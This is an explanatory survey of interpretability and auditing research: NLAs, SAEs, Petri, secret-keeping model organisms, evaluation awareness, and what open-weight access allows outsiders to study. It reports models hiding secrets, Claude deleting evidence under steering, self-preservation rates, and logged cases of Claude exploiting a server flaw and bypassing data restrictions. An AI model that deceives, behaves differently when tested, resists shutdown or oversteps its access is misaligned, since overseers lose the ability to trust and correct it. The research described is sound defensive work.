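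An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes the description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the difference between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The reconstructor (R) is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer (V) needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions.

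This formula doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs did produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer drifts during reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the descriptions may sound like plausible thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate Claude's guesses.

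The NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations after this first stage and 60 to 80% when finished. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is right, so the team checked the descriptions in several other ways.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

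They also checked the descriptions' claims about the input text and found that many were false. An NLA might correctly report that a passage was about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to identify individual errors. All these checks depend on having the text, so nobody can check claims about what the model privately believes in the same way.

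Editing experiments provide some evidence that the NLA's descriptions reflect information the model uses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description included this. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the endings were incoherent.

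Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the model organism from the 2025 auditing game. It reports that an AI investigator with an NLA uncovered the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Investigators without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but an NLA reads only one layer, and the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the motive. A real auditor might not have that advantage. The text produced by NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

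### What outsiders can run

Anthropic published the training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with NLAs already trained for several open models and a public demonstration on Neuronpedia. A comment in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Hacker News discussion of the launch, lists the models as Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

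Llama 3.3 is probably the most useful of these, because it is also the model behind AuditBench and has a public activation oracle and set of SAEs. An outside group could compare NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs on 56 models with known answers. AuditBench came out before NLAs and didn't test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, without having studied it carefully, that an NLA usually still works after further fine-tuning of the model it reads. If that holds for Llama 3.3, the group wouldn't have to train a new NLA.

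Training an NLA for another model takes considerably more compute than training an oracle. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A typical gpt-oss chain of thought in Young's study was about 950 tokens long, so describing every token would require generating nearly half a million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

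Some of this expense may be unnecessary. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, describe a method called HARP that trains nothing. They stored 26 million activations from public text, each with the words around it. An AI agent looks up the stored activations most similar to the one under study, reads the matching passages and guesses a shared theme. It then averages some of those activations to get a direction u, and subtracts that theme from the original:

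a′ = a − (a · u) u

Here u has length 1. The agent searches again with what is left, so the next set of passages shows a different theme. Unlike an oracle, HARP shows the passages and directions behind its answer, so a researcher can check them.

On Gemma 2, HARP covered the main topics of a passage better than either Gemma Scope's SAEs or the published activation oracle, with scores 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. The comparison wasn't quite even, because HARP did poorly on summaries of laws until the researchers added legal documents to its database, which they couldn't do for the other tools without retraining them. They fairly count this flexibility as a strength, but it also means that someone has to notice what the database is missing. Researchers who make future claims for oracles and NLAs should at least compare them with this kind of search.

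### Petri and Bloom

Most of the tools described so far require access to a model's weights, but Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, requires only the ability to exchange messages with it. A researcher writes short "seed" instructions describing situations to try, and an AI agent expands each one into a conversation of several turns. Petri then scores the transcripts for worrying or strange behaviour so that a person can read the worst ones first. Its findings depend on the seeds. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 default seeds, which mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. When the investigator was given Petri's transcripts, its success at catching models that defer to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts, because that behaviour tends to emerge over several turns. Its success at catching models with a hidden concern for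 animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 of 64, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own.

Anthropic released a second open-source tool in 2025, Bloom, which generates behavioural evaluations automatically from a seed. Its developers validated it on a small set of model organisms. Because both tools work from a model's written responses, outsiders can use them on closed frontier models. As with any behavioural test, their main weakness is that a model could recognise the test and behave well until it's over.

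### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried making the model itself easier to interpret. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so there are too many connections to follow. A weight-sparse transformer is trained with most of its weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and researchers can trace them without first training an SAE or a transcoder. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a visualiser that Neuronpedia built with OpenAI for a weight-sparse model that writes only Python code. One of the model's neurons responds to Python's "for" keyword with positive values and to its "sorted" function with negative ones. Lin, Chanin and Hanna warn that the work isn't fully validated and advise caution before using it for research.

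The model's narrow training made labelling difficult. Comments and names in ordinary Python files contain words it had never learned, which produced meaningless activations, so Neuronpedia had to simplify the files first. Two other researchers, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, are using the same model for Weightpedia, a reference work on its individual weights. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many pieces of code, and try to write a short program that predicts when that weight will matter.

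## What have outside researchers found with these releases?

When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it named three areas of safety research that the first suite had enabled: hallucination (made-up facts in a model's output), finding secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. It linked to one paper on each. The research in those papers and several later ones required access that an API doesn't give, but in some cases the model's weights were more useful than the tools a lab had released with it.

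### How a model recognises a name

A chat model asked about a made-up basketball player may reply that it has no information or invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2 for a signal that separates names the model recognises from names it doesn't.

They asked the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about an entity right, they counted the entity as known. If it got every fact wrong, they counted the entity as unknown, and they dropped everything in between. They then gave each latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs a score:

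separation score = share of unknown entities that activate the latent − share of known entities that do

They reversed the subtraction to find latents for known entities. Because they wanted a signal that works for any kind of name, they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four kinds. A latent that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.6 on all four.

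In the smaller model, the top latent for known entities responds to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the top latent for unknown entities responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As a check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the latents for unknown entities were active more often.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the "unknown" latent made the smaller model refuse almost every time. Turning up the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in a Llama model.

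These edits were very strong, about twice the size of the activation itself, so they don't show how much the model normally relies on the latent. The researchers got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply. They also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that fetch facts about a name. These heads attend less to names the model doesn't recognise, and adding the "unknown" latent to a familiar name made them attend less to that name too.

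Nobody could do this through an API, but it's less clear that the work needed SAEs. Ferrando and colleagues used labelled examples to choose their latents, and they could have trained a linear probe on the same examples and steered with its direction. Their main results don't compare the two methods. Earlier work they cite had already used probes on a name's activations to predict how well a model would answer questions about it.

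Gemma Scope helped reveal one thing that a new probe would not have revealed. Google DeepMind had trained its SAEs on the base model, before any chat training, yet their latents controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that chat training reused a signal the model already had. Anthropic later found support for the basic result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" latents.

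Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent that separated a chat model's correct answers from its mistakes, with an AUC of 0.73. The latent came from an SAE published by an independent researcher, not from Gemma Scope. It responds to text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. People like SAEs because they can get an idea of what a latent means from the text it responds to, as in this example.

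### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on the secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). These include the Gemma 2 model with a secret word, the Llama model with coded instructions, and a second Gemma 2 model that answers health and lifestyle questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. Its training data never states the gender, so the model has to infer it.

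The researchers gave a smaller model, the auditor, one prompt and one response from the secret-keeper, along with the output of one tool. The auditor then guessed the secret. For the SAE tool, they had to choose which active latents to show it, and they ranked them by:

score = average activation × log(1 / share of text on which the latent is active)

This score favours rarely active latents. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average activation of 10 that is active on half of all text scores 6.9, while one with an average activation of 5 that is active on a thousandth of text scores 34.5.

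On ordinary prompts, SAEs and the logit lens both helped the auditor in most cases. When the researchers ran the tools on the original models, before the secret-keeping training, the extra information generally didn't help or made the auditor's guesses worse, so the useful signal came mostly from the secret. The exception was the Llama model, which could decode some of the instructions even before that training.

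Prompting worked better when the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly. Both user sampling and prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:" let the auditor guess the gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret often isn't in its activations. No method worked well on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

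Prompting would have been enough for two of the three models if the researchers could control how the reply began. AuditBench later found much the same with a larger set of hidden behaviours. Among the internal tools, lists of tokens from the activations helped the auditor more than written descriptions of SAE latents. Gemma Scope may have mainly influenced the team's choice of models, because the team only used models that already had public SAEs.

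Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that someone might uncover these secrets without any special method by holding a longer conversation with the model. They also expect secrets that emerge over long, complicated training to be more spread out in a model's activations, which would make the internal tools less effective.

### Test models that are too easy to read

A model organism is a good test only if its flaw is about as hard to find as a real one. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of these models don't meet this requirement. They studied 33 model organisms built from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 33 included some of Cywiński's secret-word models.

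For each one, they ran the model from before the special training and the model from after it on 10,000 ordinary web pages. They took activations from a middle layer on the first five tokens of each page and calculated the average change at each position:

δ = average of (activation after − activation before)

δ often revealed the subject of the special training, even though the web pages had nothing to do with it. One model had trained only on lists of numbers, which another research group had generated to give the model a hidden preference for cats. When the researchers inserted δ into a prompt that leads the model to describe an activation in words, its ten most likely answers included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke featured a cozy cat coffee.

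They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had trained on. With these clues and up to five prompts, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the clues, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of looking inside the models, because without the clues GPT-5 could only chat with them. It couldn't prefill their replies, which had worked well on two of Cywiński's models.

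Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they undid the change in one direction only:

new activation = the part of the original model's activation along δ + the rest of the fine-tuned model's activation

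If δ points along the second of two numbers, and the activation is (3, 2) in the original model and (4, 6) in the fine-tuned one, the edit keeps the fine-tuned model's 4 and restores the original model's 2, giving (4, 2). This edit made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, which fits the theory. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text. The Gemma result was unclear because almost any edit of this kind harmed that model.

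Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten that taught the intended behaviour removed much of it, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 on average no longer did well enough to identify the subject. But the mixing also made the Llama model learn less of what the researchers were trying to teach it. They recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

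This study needed the weights from before and after the special training, but no SAEs or transcoders. It therefore supports publishing successive versions of a model more than it supports publishing interpretability tools. It is also less useful for studying a finished commercial model, because ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

Google DeepMind's example of training safer models was a paper by Helena Casademunt and colleagues on ablating unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. Casademunt also worked on the study of traces, where the team tried her method as another way to remove them, with limited effect. Because removing traces is a different task from preventing unsafe behaviour, we can infer little from this result about how well the method does what it was designed for.

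### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

Researchers usually use attribution graphs to explain one answer at a time. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) asked whether a computer could use thousands of these graphs to detect mistakes. They studied Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and drew a graph for each step of its written reasoning. They calculated statistics from each graph, such as how many latents were active, how strongly those latents influenced the answer and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct. The tasks were logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

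| Task | Classifier using graphs (AUC) | Best alternative (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The best alternative to the graphs in each case used only the model's output probabilities, so looking inside the model helped only when the researchers used graphs. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a circuit-tracing tool did something simpler methods couldn't. But the probes may have been weak, because they used the average activation over each step, and Boppana and colleagues needed attention probes to get good results on gpt-oss's reasoning.

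It also isn't clear how much the arrows in the graph contributed. On arithmetic, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.91 without the statistics about the graph's shape, and to 0.88 without those about individual latents. Some of the latent statistics measure influence, which comes from the graph, but others measure only how active the latents were. A classifier that used the latents' activations without any graph would have been a useful comparison and would have needed much less compute.

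The classifier isn't ready for practical use. To catch 95% of the mistakes, it would have to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. It also transferred badly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, worse than the method based on output probabilities. Training on all three tasks together fixed most of this problem, so the classifier can learn several kinds of mistake but has to see examples of each. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to serve as an everyday checker and present it as a way to study errors.

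A researcher can trace the classifier's warning back to a particular latent and see what to change, which an ordinary detector such as a probe doesn't allow. The researchers corrected the model's mistakes this way in two selected examples. In one, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph led to a latent in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other example, they fixed the mistake by strengthening a latent that hadn't been active enough.

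The Meta team used the circuit-tracer code that Anthropic released, so it didn't have to write its own graph software. It did train its own transcoders, which it published. Training them would have been much harder for an outside group without Meta's computing budget.

Graphs can also raise doubts about what a model's reasoning text means. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then reconsider an answer, which looks like doubt. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced one such "Wait" using transcoders meant to capture what reasoning training had changed in a model. The main contributors were latents that promote words like "Wait" and latents that respond to the prompt's formatting. The researchers found no latents for checking the answer or for uncertainty, and the proposed answer, 70, had no meaningful influence on the "Wait".

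This could mean that the model writes "Wait" partly out of habit. But the evidence is a single graph, and any checking done by parts of the model that reasoning training didn't change might not appear as separate latents. Boppana and colleagues found that such moments in gpt-oss tended to come before a change in the answer predicted from its activations, so the word isn't always filler. A probe could show that a model is uncertain when it writes "Wait", but not what led it to write the word, which the graph let the researchers investigate.

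### Have researchers moved on to Gemma Scope 2?

Some researchers have moved to newer suites, but others were still publishing safety work based on the 2024 suite well into 2026. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, a July 2026 study of using SAE latents to control a model's safety behaviour, mainly uses the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and one of its original SAEs. Older suites let researchers compare their results with earlier work, and the smaller models run on cheaper hardware.

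*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how deeply models refuse dangerous biology requests, also used the original Gemma Scope for its main results. The team wanted to include Gemma 4, which had no official SAEs, so they trained one themselves, as they had already done for Gemma 2. One of their Gemma 2 SAEs had 6,144 latents. They trained it on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, using about 222 passages of text close to hazardous biology along with harmless biology. Outsiders can therefore build a small tool for a narrow question without a lab's help, though they won't learn much from an SAE like this about anything outside biology.

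A published SAE can also fail without an obvious error. The July study used Llama Scope, a suite for Llama models, and found that a popular software library didn't automatically apply the SAEs' thresholds or rescale the activations correctly. Leaving out either step produced meaningless latents. A team that missed this might have concluded that the SAEs were useless.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) makes fuller use of the new suite. It tests whether automatic labels for latents still fit when researchers translate a text, write it in another script or reword it. The study covers every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and repeats its main analysis on two smaller ones, where the overall pattern was the same. The SAEs were essential here because the study is about the SAEs and their labels, so it helps researchers judge their tools more than a model's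 safety.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) also used tools that others had trained. It used transcoders for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to draw attribution graphs and find latents related to deception. Steering with these latents predictably moved the model's responses between deceptive and non-deceptive. The researchers suggest that transcoders could help monitor models for early signs of malicious behaviour. Showing this would require evidence beyond steering, because a latent that can push a model into deception isn't necessarily active whenever the model deceives. A monitor based on transcoders would also have to beat a linear probe, which SAE latents failed to do when Smith and colleagues tested them on harmful requests.

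### How independent are the researchers?

Many of these "outside" studies have lab employees as co-authors. The table covers the studies of names, secrets, traces of fine-tuning, reasoning mistakes and deception.

| Study | Authors | Authors at companies that build frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | 4 | 2 (Google DeepMind) |
| Cywiński and colleagues | 7 | 5 (3 at Google DeepMind, 2 at Anthropic) |
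| Minder and colleagues | 7 | 1 (Google DeepMind) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 | 5 (Meta) |
| Lim and colleagues | 3 | 0 |

That makes 13 of 26 authorships, counting Zheng Zhao, a University of Edinburgh researcher who did the work as an intern at Meta. Only the deception study, by a team at Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, has no author from such a company. Neel Nanda co-wrote three of the five studies, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote two. Both helped build Gemma Scope, as did Arthur Conmy, who co-led supervision of the study of secrets.

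The labs had a smaller role in the day-to-day work than the count suggests. The three papers with Google DeepMind authors all came out of MATS, a research training programme where people from universities and elsewhere run a project with an experienced mentor. Julian Minder led the study of traces and ran all its experiments, while Nanda was one of three advisers. Bartosz Cywiński trained most of the secret-keeping models and ran the experiments. Anthropic's Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks came up with the model that follows coded instructions, and Wang prepared its data.

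Still, these researchers had regular advice from people who knew the tools' weaknesses and which questions were worth asking. A student with the same files but no such advice might have got much less out of them. The five studies can't show how much the mentoring mattered. They are also a small sample, and an unrepresentative one, since two are included because Google DeepMind chose to mention them.

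Lab authors may also be inclined to present their own tools favourably. There is little sign of this in the study of secrets, which found that prompting beat SAEs even though three of its authors had worked on Gemma Scope. A bigger concern is that the same few people advise so many projects. If they favour a method or overlook a problem, it could affect several papers that appear to support one another.

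### Has any of this changed what labs do?

The clearest change is in how researchers build test models. For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on small, specialised datasets. The study of traces then showed that such training can make a secret unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues retrained the models with ten unrelated chat examples for every specialised one. They now say that the earlier training made internal tools "unrealistically effective" on the secret-word model.

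Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on that paper, so the finding changed how some lab researchers test interpretability tools, though Nanda co-wrote both papers and already knew of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of ordinary and specialised conversations when they trained some of the AuditBench models, but they may have done so for other reasons.

There is much less evidence that this research has changed commercial models. None of the papers on names, secrets, traces and reasoning mistakes reports that a company trained or tested a product differently because of its results. Google DeepMind credits Gemma Scope with enabling research on training safer models, which is a weaker claim than saying that Gemini was trained more safely. Companies don't always explain why they change their training, so outside work could have had more influence than the published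 record suggests.

Negative results have had a more visible effect on the labs' research plans. In 2025, Google DeepMind made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of disappointing results from other groups as well as its own.

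## What can only a developer's own staff study, and can other access make up for it?

A model may behave well in a safety test partly because it has recognised the test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". It's a serious problem because safety tests assume that a model will act much the same way once people are using it. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of its own and other companies' models.

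Anthropic's staff have looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude and tried to suppress them. Outside researchers have tried much the same with similar methods on open-weight models, so comparing the results is a good way to see what Anthropic's staff gained from their extra access.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, describes the most detailed experiments. The team first looked for directions in the model's activations related to testing. Some were SAE latents, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others were the differences in activations between paired prompts, one describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing and the other describing it as an AI talking to a user.

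The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn while it worked through invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. In one, the model had leaked company secrets and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan.

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention testing | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
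|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

Most directions had less effect than the highest figures suggest, typically 0 to 5% on the first test. As a control, the team also steered along ten random SAE latents at the same strength. This produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour from the other directions probably wasn't just the result of a large edit damaging the model. But the control doesn't completely rule out damage. In the compliance scenario, the steered model deleted the files without any of the deliberation that usually comes before such an action, and Anthropic accepts that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

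The unsteered model's output didn't mention testing in that scenario, yet steering still changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model had recognised the test, which nobody could have learned from the text alone.

The team also repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of the model. With the same kind of steering, the snapshot misbehaved more often than the finished model, and in some cases more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model's behaviour also improved in ways that didn't depend on it. It adds that the model need not be scheming, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles.

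Steering soon became a routine part of Anthropic's testing. The company's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from all its models, calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in judging whether a model is safe. Staff ran most of the important evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without steering. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, steering made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions and had little effect on other tests.

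Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, assessing whether a request is a test might be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right, but only someone with Claude's weights could run the necessary experiment.

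The same pattern appeared in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on its system card, reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. Steering against these signs again made the model cooperate more with misuse but barely changed deception or power-seeking. The notes treat the other 71% of scenarios as more reliable evidence, which is justified only if the method detected nearly every case of awareness.

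### The same experiment on open-weight models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Working at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, they used 16 pairs of short prompts that were alike except for who the model was talking to:

direction = average of (activation for "a real user" − activation for "an AI evaluator")

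Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for the first kind of prompt and (1, 1) for the second. The direction is their difference, (2, 0), so an activation with a larger first number looks more like real use. The pairs came from a 2025 paper co-written by Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda, so even this part of the outside team's method came from people with ties to the labs.

When the researchers used this direction as a probe, it distinguished real ChatGPT conversations from an honesty benchmark in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but it did worse than chance at some other layers. The models therefore have some internal signal that separates the two, although benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style.

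Suppressing the signal was harder to test because the models hardly ever mentioned being tested, so there were almost no mentions for steering towards "a real user" to remove. Another model judged 3,000 responses from each one, and at least 93.9% showed no sign of evaluation awareness. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of the invented temptations. Steering the other way raised the average score for mentioning tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in three of the four models the team steered. The fourth, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave irregular results and many empty responses.

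Heidari and colleagues measured what the models wrote about tests. They did not measure whether the models behaved worse, which was Anthropic's main concern. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did measure behaviour, using a test of whether models favour their own preservation. It reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in Nemotron, an open-weight model with 49 billion parameters, left the rate of self-preservation almost unchanged, while steering towards awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression may have had little effect because Nemotron seldom recognised the test to begin with. Its responses used words connected with testing only 0.8% of the time without steering, and 5.2% when steered towards awareness.

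Outsiders can also repeat Anthropic's random-direction control. In Nayan, Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made it worse at telling tests from real use, while steering in random directions had no such effect. The targeted steering also made the model slightly less accurate on general tasks.

The outside teams had a workable method but mostly lacked a model with the problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned testing, even in scenarios where an AI agent could misbehave. Size is probably part of the reason, since Chaudhary, Su and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness grows with model size across several open-weight families.

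### What Anthropic's staff had

Access to Claude's weights was the most obvious advantage, but Anthropic's researchers also had sparse autoencoders already trained on Claude. The comparison with the earlier snapshot also required a checkpoint.

Staff could also see the reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks a model practises on and the rules for scoring its attempts. For the Risk Report, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 detailed information about each environment, along with the company's full training code, and asked it to rate how far each one might encourage power-seeking. The grader failed to run on a few environments, and none of the rest scored above 18 out of 100. Outsiders cannot check those ratings. *Section 4b*, another part of the notes on Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that used SAE latents to search training transcripts for signs of deception, reward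 hacking and evaluation awareness.

Usage logs made Anthropic's tests more realistic. Its automated auditor could draw on transcripts of high-stakes internal work, and staff analysed conversations that pilot customers had agreed to share. Heidari and colleagues had to use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as their sample of real use, and those conversations have little in common with the work of an agent inside a company's systems.

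Staff can also find problems in logs that no test was designed to detect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company considers these cases much less serious than its earlier security incidents. It withheld many of the details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing the organisations' weaknesses. That is a good reason, but without the details outsiders can't check the company's judgment of how serious the cases were.

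Compute and staff also limit what outsiders can study. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues cited computing limits when they left two of their six models out of the steering experiments. Each run needed only one or two H100 chips, but trying many layers, strengths and checkpoints took 3,374 runs.

Ordinary customers can lose access they used to have. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting developers prefill Claude's replies, because people had used prefilling to get harmful answers. The change may well have made Claude safer, but it took away one of the most successful auditing tools in AuditBench.

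Outsiders have five main ways to get some of what they are missing.

| Route | What it supplies | Who can use it | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open models | Training data, code and checkpoints | Anyone | Yes |
| Large open-weight models | A more capable model's weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Yes |
| Shared research computing | Hardware | Researchers whom the service accepts | Probably, since the models are public |
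| Staged release | Supervised access to a model before its weights are public | People whom the developer has vetted | Depends on the developer's terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially everything staff can see | Organisations that the developer lets in | Depends on the agreement |

### The training record: Olmo

Outsiders have learned more about where evaluation awareness comes from by studying Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, than they could from any Claude system card. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) starts from a finding by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that responses mentioning testing roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. Both models have 32 billion parameters, and Olmo 3.1 is Olmo 3 with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

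They tested checkpoints from throughout training on 444 harmful requests, with eight responses to each. Even at the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned testing. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other, then cut it sharply. Reinforcement learning then raised it by about half on average.

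Heidari and colleagues tested Olmo 3 at the same stages with questions from the honesty benchmark. The table gives the share of responses in which the judge found any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Finished reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

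In both studies, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning increased mentions of testing. DPO had almost no effect on the larger model here, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk found a drop. The studies used different prompts, so that drop may apply mainly to harmful requests.

Because Ai2 publishes its training data, Bharadwaj and Kirk could look for the cause of Olmo's habit of mentioning testing. The example responses for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of the responses to 6,735 safety-related prompts mentioned testing. Olmo apparently learned much of the habit by imitating them.

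The data explains the effect of DPO less well. About 8% of the preferred responses mentioned testing, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that mentions fell because 8% is still lower than 21%. But a commenter on their post objects that DPO learns from the difference between the two kinds of response, so if preferred responses mention testing more often, training should encourage the habit however low the overall rate. The objection seems right, at least in the simple case the commenter describes, so something else probably caused the drop. The datasets' names also suggest that Ai2 made them for its 7-billion-parameter model, while the checkpoints came from the larger one.

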